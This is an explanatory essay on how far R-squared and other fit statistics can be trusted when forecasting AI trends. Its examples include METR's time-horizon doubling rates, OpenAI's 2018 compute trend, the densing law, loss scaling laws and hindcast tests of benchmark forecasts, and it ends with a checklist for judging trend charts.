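The outcome was measured on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported on 20 November that public models reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

Models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025, 20 months before November 2026. The table extends that horizon at each of the rates in METR's paper and adds three other forecasts. METR's fitted line reaches 167 hours, a month of work, in mid-2029, which implies a horizon of about 7 hours in November 2026.

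| Forecast for November 2026 | Hours | Factor error |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of Ge and colleagues' sigmoid | 3.4 | 8 too low |
| METR's fitted line | 7 | 4 too low |
| One hour, doubling every 207 days | 8 | 3.5 too low |
| One hour, doubling every 172 days | 12 | 2.3 too low |
| o3's 110 minutes, doubling every 207 days | 13 | 2.1 too low |
| One hour, doubling every 143 days | 19 | 1.4 too low |
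| One hour, doubling every three months | 100 | 4 too high |

Growth continued, as METR's exponential implied but the sigmoid did not. A forecast of no change would have been 27 times too low, so even the slowest exponential in the table was far more accurate. But the headline rate was too slow. Even doubling every 166 days, the fast end of its 95% interval, gives a time horizon of only 13 hours. The interval covers uncertainty about the tasks and runs but not changes in the growth rate, which Kwa and colleagues had said were among the main sources of uncertainty.

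A prediction interval for a single new model is wider. For 12 points with these dates and an R-squared of 0.96, the standard formula gives a range of about 2 to 27 hours, so the actual result is at the very edge. If R-squared had been 0.98, the range would have ended at 18 hours, and the same forecast would have looked more certain even though its error was unchanged.

Forecasts using recent growth rates were more accurate than those using the long-run rate, though not reliably. Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time, applied to GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, gives about 25 hours for November 2026. The three-month rate also came from recent models, but its forecast was too high by nearly as much as the forecast from METR's fitted line was too low. Starting from the latest model's horizon instead of the fitted line also improved accuracy, as it did in Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts.

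Two forecasts from early 2026 show how hard the speed-up was to judge while it was happening. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March, after joining METR and seeing the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra considered this much too low and guessed that models would pass 100 hours. The November result is close to the January forecast. *METR Time Horizons* also made a forecast, that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to scale up reinforcement learning, the training method behind reasoning models. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months shows no slowdown so far, but the forecast also covers 2027.

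All these factor errors are approximate, because METR changed the tasks between the forecast and the outcome. The reported figures also don't quite fit together. Going from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, not 3.6, and going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 27 in November means doubling only about every eight months. Differences between the old and new tasks could easily account for both gaps, as could the wide uncertainty about Opus 4.6. If the 27 hours were too high or too low by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the 207-day forecast would have been too low by a factor of between 1.5 and 8. At 1.5, the long-run rate would look fairly accurate, but the sigmoid's ceiling would still be too low by a factor of more than three.

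The outcome also covers a limited kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This doesn't count against the 2025 forecast, which was about software tasks, but it does mean that the 27-hour result can't confirm the trend line as a forecast of AI ability in general.

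Ranking the curves by R-squared would have misled a forecaster. The sigmoid had an R-squared of about 0.99 on the original scale and the largest error in the table. The long-run line had at least 0.96 on the log scale and was about four times too low, while the faster trend since 2023 had 0.93 and was closer to the growth that followed. These values come from different scales and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, and one outcome can't establish a general rule. The forecasts all depend on whether growth sped up around 2024, and by how much. In April 2025, o3's position above the line was a clue that it had, but R-squared included that gap only as one more residual.

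## Fit statistics in claims about AI compute, scaling laws and benchmarks

METR's trend line was too low because growth sped up. An earlier AI trend line, equally well known in its day, was far too high because growth slowed down.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the computing power, or compute, used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had grown more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go. OpenAI concluded that "as long as this trend continues", it was worth preparing for AI systems far beyond those of the time.

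A 300,000-fold increase is 5.5 orders of magnitude. Over that range, R-squared is about 0.97 if the points scatter around an exponential by a factor of two, and still 0.87 if they scatter by a factor of four. OpenAI also selected the points. Its caption, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, describes them as relatively well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time. Points chosen this way are close to a series of records, which almost has to rise.

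The trend ended at about the time OpenAI published it. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* estimated the compute used in later large experiments and found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, whereas the trend implied about ten. An extrapolation from 2018 was therefore at least 500 times too high by 2021.

Epoch AI has since built a database of more than 3,000 AI models. The table compares OpenAI's rate with three of Epoch AI's, from its *Training compute of frontier AI models*, *Data on AI Models* and list of key findings.

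| Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs (OpenAI) | 2012–2018 | 11.5-fold | 3.4 months |
| Frontier models (Epoch AI) | after 2018 | 4.2-fold | 5.8 months |
| Notable models (Epoch AI) | since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 5.6 months |
| Frontier language models (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 months |

A forecast at OpenAI's rate rises above Epoch's post-2018 trend by a factor of 2.7 a year, which compounds to about 20 after three years and 1,200 after seven. The 500-fold error after three years is larger, probably because that comparison starts from the largest single run of its day, while Epoch's trend describes frontier models as a group.

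Epoch dates the slowdown to between October 2016 and August 2019 (80% interval) and adds that other descriptions of the data are possible. An analyst in May 2018 would have had few or no data points from the slower period, so no test on the data available then could have helped much.

A spending estimate would have helped more than a fit statistic in judging whether the growth in AI compute could continue. Soon after OpenAI's post, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the pace "astoundingly fast" and asked what would follow if it continued. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years and the rest of the growth came from spending, spending per run would have to rise about eightfold a year. A run that cost $1 million would cost $36 billion after five years and $2.4 trillion after seven. Epoch finds that most of the growth in compute has come from increased spending,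 so the assumption to examine was that spending could keep rising at this rate.

### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues fitted a similar line to the efficiency of large language models (LLMs) in *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024). They defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores as the model. Among 29 open models, density rose from below 0.1 for Llama-1, released in February 2023, to about 3 for the best recent ones. A log-linear fit to the highest density at each date gave a doubling time of about 3.3 months. The paper reports an R-squared of about 0.93 in its summary and 0.912 in its text.

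An R-squared of 0.912 over a thirtyfold rise implies scatter around the line of a factor of about 1.4, or about six weeks of growth. This is a close fit, but it uses only record-setting models, so it is based on fewer than 29 points.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that about every three months, a model half the size can match the current best. They expected this to continue for a considerable period because they expected heavy investment to continue. But the rate had already changed in their own data. On one benchmark for which they had older models, density doubled every 144 days before ChatGPT's release and every 95 days after it.

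The researchers did hold out some data. To convert benchmark scores into effective sizes, they used models with under four billion parameters to fit a curve relating scores to prediction error, then checked the curve on two much larger models. This tested the curve but not the trend over time.

The trend has since been partly tested. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes the published version of the study, which covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. The doubling time changed little because the new fit pools old and new models, so the small change is weak evidence that the trend continued. If density had followed the original trend until December 2024 and then stopped growing, a line fitted through evenly spaced dates up to April 2025 would also show a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Testing the original line on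 the new models alone would have been far more informative.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested whether the densing law applies to factual knowledge by asking models 1,400 questions whose answers they can't work out by reasoning. If it did, accuracy at a given model size should have risen by 1.29 percentage points a month. Across 100 open models it rose by 0.13 points, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. A small new model may therefore match a large old one on Xiao and colleagues' benchmarks but answer far fewer factual questions correctly. Li accepts the law for reasoning and following instructions, so this result doesn't refute the original trend.

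Li also fits a line relating accuracy on these questions to the logarithm of parameter count for 93 open models. Its R-squared is 0.910, almost the same as the densing law's. But the models span four orders of magnitude in size, so the scatter is wider, and the 90% prediction interval extends a factor of about three in either direction. Li reports that interval prominently and calls the method deliberately coarse. When Li left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48, and 14% of the estimates were off by more than a factor of three.

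### Scaling laws and the range effect

A scaling law relates a model's error to the compute, data or parameters used to train it. The error is usually loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text or other data it has not seen. In the simplest version, loss is proportional to x^(−c), where x is the amount of compute and c is a constant. On a log-log plot, this is a straight line with slope −c.

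The range formula still applies, except that the line's total fall, D, is now c multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude that x covers. With an exponent of 0.05 and scatter of 2%, R-squared is 0.74 if the experiments cover one order of magnitude of compute, 0.92 for two and 0.99 for six. A research group that can afford to train some very large models will therefore report a higher R-squared than a group that can't, even if both groups' results follow the same law with the same scatter.

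Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found this effect in published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. In one set of models, scores on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. A second set with a wider range of losses showed the trend more clearly.

Most losses also have a floor, because some of what a model has to predict is random. The usual formula adds a constant E for it:

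loss = E + A·x^(−c)

A loss that follows E + A·x^(−c), where E is a floor above zero, is not a straight line on log-log axes, but a straight line can still fit it well. Suppose that E and A are both 1, c is 0.3 and x runs from 1 to 1,000. A line fitted to seven evenly spaced points on the log-log chart has an R-squared of 0.96, but its slope implies an exponent of 0.08 instead of 0.3. At x = 10,000, the line predicts a loss of 0.88, which is impossible because it is below the floor, while the actual value is 1.06. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that leaving out the floor can easily make exponents too low by more than a factor of two in practice.

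### Judging a law by its extrapolation

The argument for a stricter standard goes back to *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* (Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai, 2022), which recommended validating scaling laws by extrapolation loss, the error at scales larger than those used for the fit. Earlier researchers had generally reported the best-fitting parameters.

In one paper's main example, researchers trained an image classifier on up to 500 million examples and fitted five curves that level off at an error floor, with exponents from −0.24 to −0.40. All five overlapped on the data. The best-fitting exponent was −0.24, but −0.40 best predicted the error at one to two billion examples. With an exponent of −0.24, ten times as much data removes 42% of the error above the floor, compared with 60% for −0.40.

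They then compared four types of curve on about 90 tasks, fitting each curve to the first half of the data range and scoring it on the second. For five translation models, a straight log-log line was off by about 19% to 30%, while their own curve was off by 1% to 3%. Their curve also did best on more than 70% of the image tasks, but only tied with an existing curve on a set of harder language tasks. These tests extend the data by a factor of two at most, so they provide little evidence of how well the curves would extrapolate a hundredfold.

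### How far recent scaling laws extrapolate

Several studies from 2026 extrapolate far beyond the runs they fitted, some of them very accurately. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law for particle-physics models to small training runs and used it to predict the loss of five larger runs, which took up to 113 times as much compute as any run in the fit. The average error was 0.26% and the largest was 0.66%.

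Such percentages should be compared with a baseline, because loss changes slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.05, a 113-fold increase in compute lowers loss by only 21%, so a forecast of no change would be just 27% too high. A 1% error in loss would correspond to an error of about 22% in compute. By that standard, the particle-physics forecasts are still very good.

The choice of formula affects predictions even when every candidate fits well. The standard formula, named after the language model Chinchilla, adds separate terms for parameters and training data to a fixed minimum. *Skaling* (2026) tested it against a new formula on 112 large training runs that were not used to fit either one. The new formula's average error was 0.60%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's. The Chinchilla formula's error was higher than its average, at 3.47%, for models with a near-optimal balance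 of parameters and data, which developers usually care about most.

In-sample error can be close to extrapolation error. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a scaling law four times, each time to models below a different size limit, and used each fit to predict all the larger models. With the lowest limit, the error was about 5% in sample and 8% on the larger models. With the other three limits, the two errors were almost equal.

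Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, compare fit and extrapolation in the most detail. They fitted their own formula and several rivals to nine sets of training runs. For each set, they then withheld either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data to test extrapolation. Their formula had the best in-sample fit of all the published formulas on all nine sets, and it extrapolated best in 16 of the 18 tests. This is evidence that a better fit can indicate better extrapolation, although their formula also has three more parameters than Chinchilla's.

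One of the two exceptions used small language models trained on simple children's stories. The table shows typical errors for four of the formulas when predicting the runs with the most compute.

| Formula | In-sample error | Error on withheld runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu | 8% | 20% |
| Muennighoff | 9% | 8% |
| Chinchilla | 15% | 18% |
| Farseer | 30% | 14% |

The formula with the best fit had the largest extrapolation error of the four, while the one with the worst fit came second. Bryant and Liu took these exceptions as a reason to attach prediction intervals to every scaling law. They calculate the intervals by hindcasting. They fit the formula to the 40% of runs that used the least compute, record its errors on the rest, then move the cutoff up in steps of 5% and repeat.

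*Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds that a scaling law can overfit the choice of test data. When the evaluation uses only a few data sets, the models that look best on them may do worse on another, so a low fitting error is not enough to show that the law is reliable.

Scaling laws probably extrapolate better than trends over time because researchers control the horizontal axis. They can keep the design and training method fixed while adding compute, and they can test a forecast by training one more model. Bryant and Liu stress that each fit depends on the chosen design and training method. A scaling law therefore can't predict how much compute companies will buy next year or what new training methods they will invent, and a trend over time depends on both.

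Readers often can't check the published fits. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most left out details needed to reproduce their results.

### From loss to benchmark scores

Scores on tasks such as answering questions or fixing software matter more to most people than loss does, but they are harder to extrapolate. Lourie and colleagues reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. Scores on the others were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, got worse, or changed direction.

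Average scores over many tasks are steadier than scores on single tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by David Owen, which found that compute predicts overall performance on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, but not performance on individual tasks.

Forecasts that go only a short way beyond the fitted data can work well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted benchmark accuracy for training runs that used up to 6.7 times as much compute as those in the fit, with an average error below three percentage points. The fit left out models that scored within five points of random guessing, where results are noisiest. A simple power law did slightly better than a more flexible curve and was less sensitive to where the fitted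 data ended.

In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) measured how forecasts get less accurate as the gap in compute between the fitted models and the target grows. They used eight sizes of one family of language models, covering about five orders of magnitude of compute, and tried to predict how often the largest would solve school math problems. Forecasts from compute became reliable only when the fit included models with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. When a problem counted as solved if any of 10,000 attempts succeeded, the fit had to include models with about a thirtieth. A law that treated parameters and training data separately fitted the data more closely, but it didn't predict the largest model's score significantly better.

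### Backtesting forecasts of AI agents

Pimpale and colleagues used 38 language models and six benchmarks to compare six ways of predicting the best models' scores from compute or release date. Two of the methods predicted the score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it into a score with an S-curve. That measure was either Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of answers, or PC-1, the single number that best summarizes a model's results across benchmarks.

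All four straight lines had an R-squared above 0.91. Pimpale and colleagues then split the models by date into four groups and hindcast each of the last three from the groups before it. The table shows the root-mean-square errors in percentage points.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

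Among the four methods that used a straight line, the largest error was 2.4 times the smallest. Predicting a score from compute through Elo was much less accurate than predicting it from compute directly, even though compute and Elo had a close linear relationship. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each group had few models at the frontier. Some test periods were only two months long, so the hindcasts give little evidence about forecasts a year ahead, as Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge.

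They nevertheless made such forecasts, using release date and Elo because both are public for most leading models. They predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, among the highest scores at the time. The forecast was about six points too high, within the 9.5-point error of the hindcasts. But scores can't exceed 100%, which limits how wrong a forecast this high can be.

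One forecast for a benchmark of AI research tasks, where a score of 1 matches human experts, was that the best models would reach 1 around December 2026. The 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Readers could not have inferred that the interval was nearly eight years wide from the fit's R-squared, which was above 0.91.

### One line or two in Epoch's index

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many benchmark results into one score. It uses a logistic model in which each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. A straight line in the index is therefore comparable to a straight line on a log axis.

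Analysts have fitted the rise in the index's top score both with a single line and with two segments that meet in 2024, the second nearly twice as steep as the first. If the growth rate increases by 90% halfway through a noise-free record, a single line still fits with an R-squared of 0.98, but its slope is 24% lower than the actual slope at the end of the record.

The line with a breakpoint will always fit at least as well as a single straight line, so its R-squared is no reason to prefer it. The appearance of reasoning models in 2024 is a better reason, because it gives the breakpoint's date some support from outside the data. The decisive test is to make hindcasts from several dates after the apparent break and see which slope came closer. The steeper line could still become the worse forecast if progress slows again.

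### What to ask about a trend chart

- How far do the points typically lie from the line, as a factor? If a chart gives only R-squared and the range of values, the range formula provides a rough answer.
- How many independent points are there? Successive versions of one model, or snapshots from a single training run, share most of their causes and count for less than their number suggests.
- Which other curves did the analyst try, and how far apart are their forecasts at the date or scale in question? The comparison is fair only if all the curves were fitted and scored on the same axis.
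- How large were the hindcast errors at the distance being forecast? Errors two months ahead don't establish accuracy two years ahead, and a scaling law that works for ten times the compute may fail at a thousand times. If nobody has made a hindcast, a reader with the data can often make one in a few minutes.
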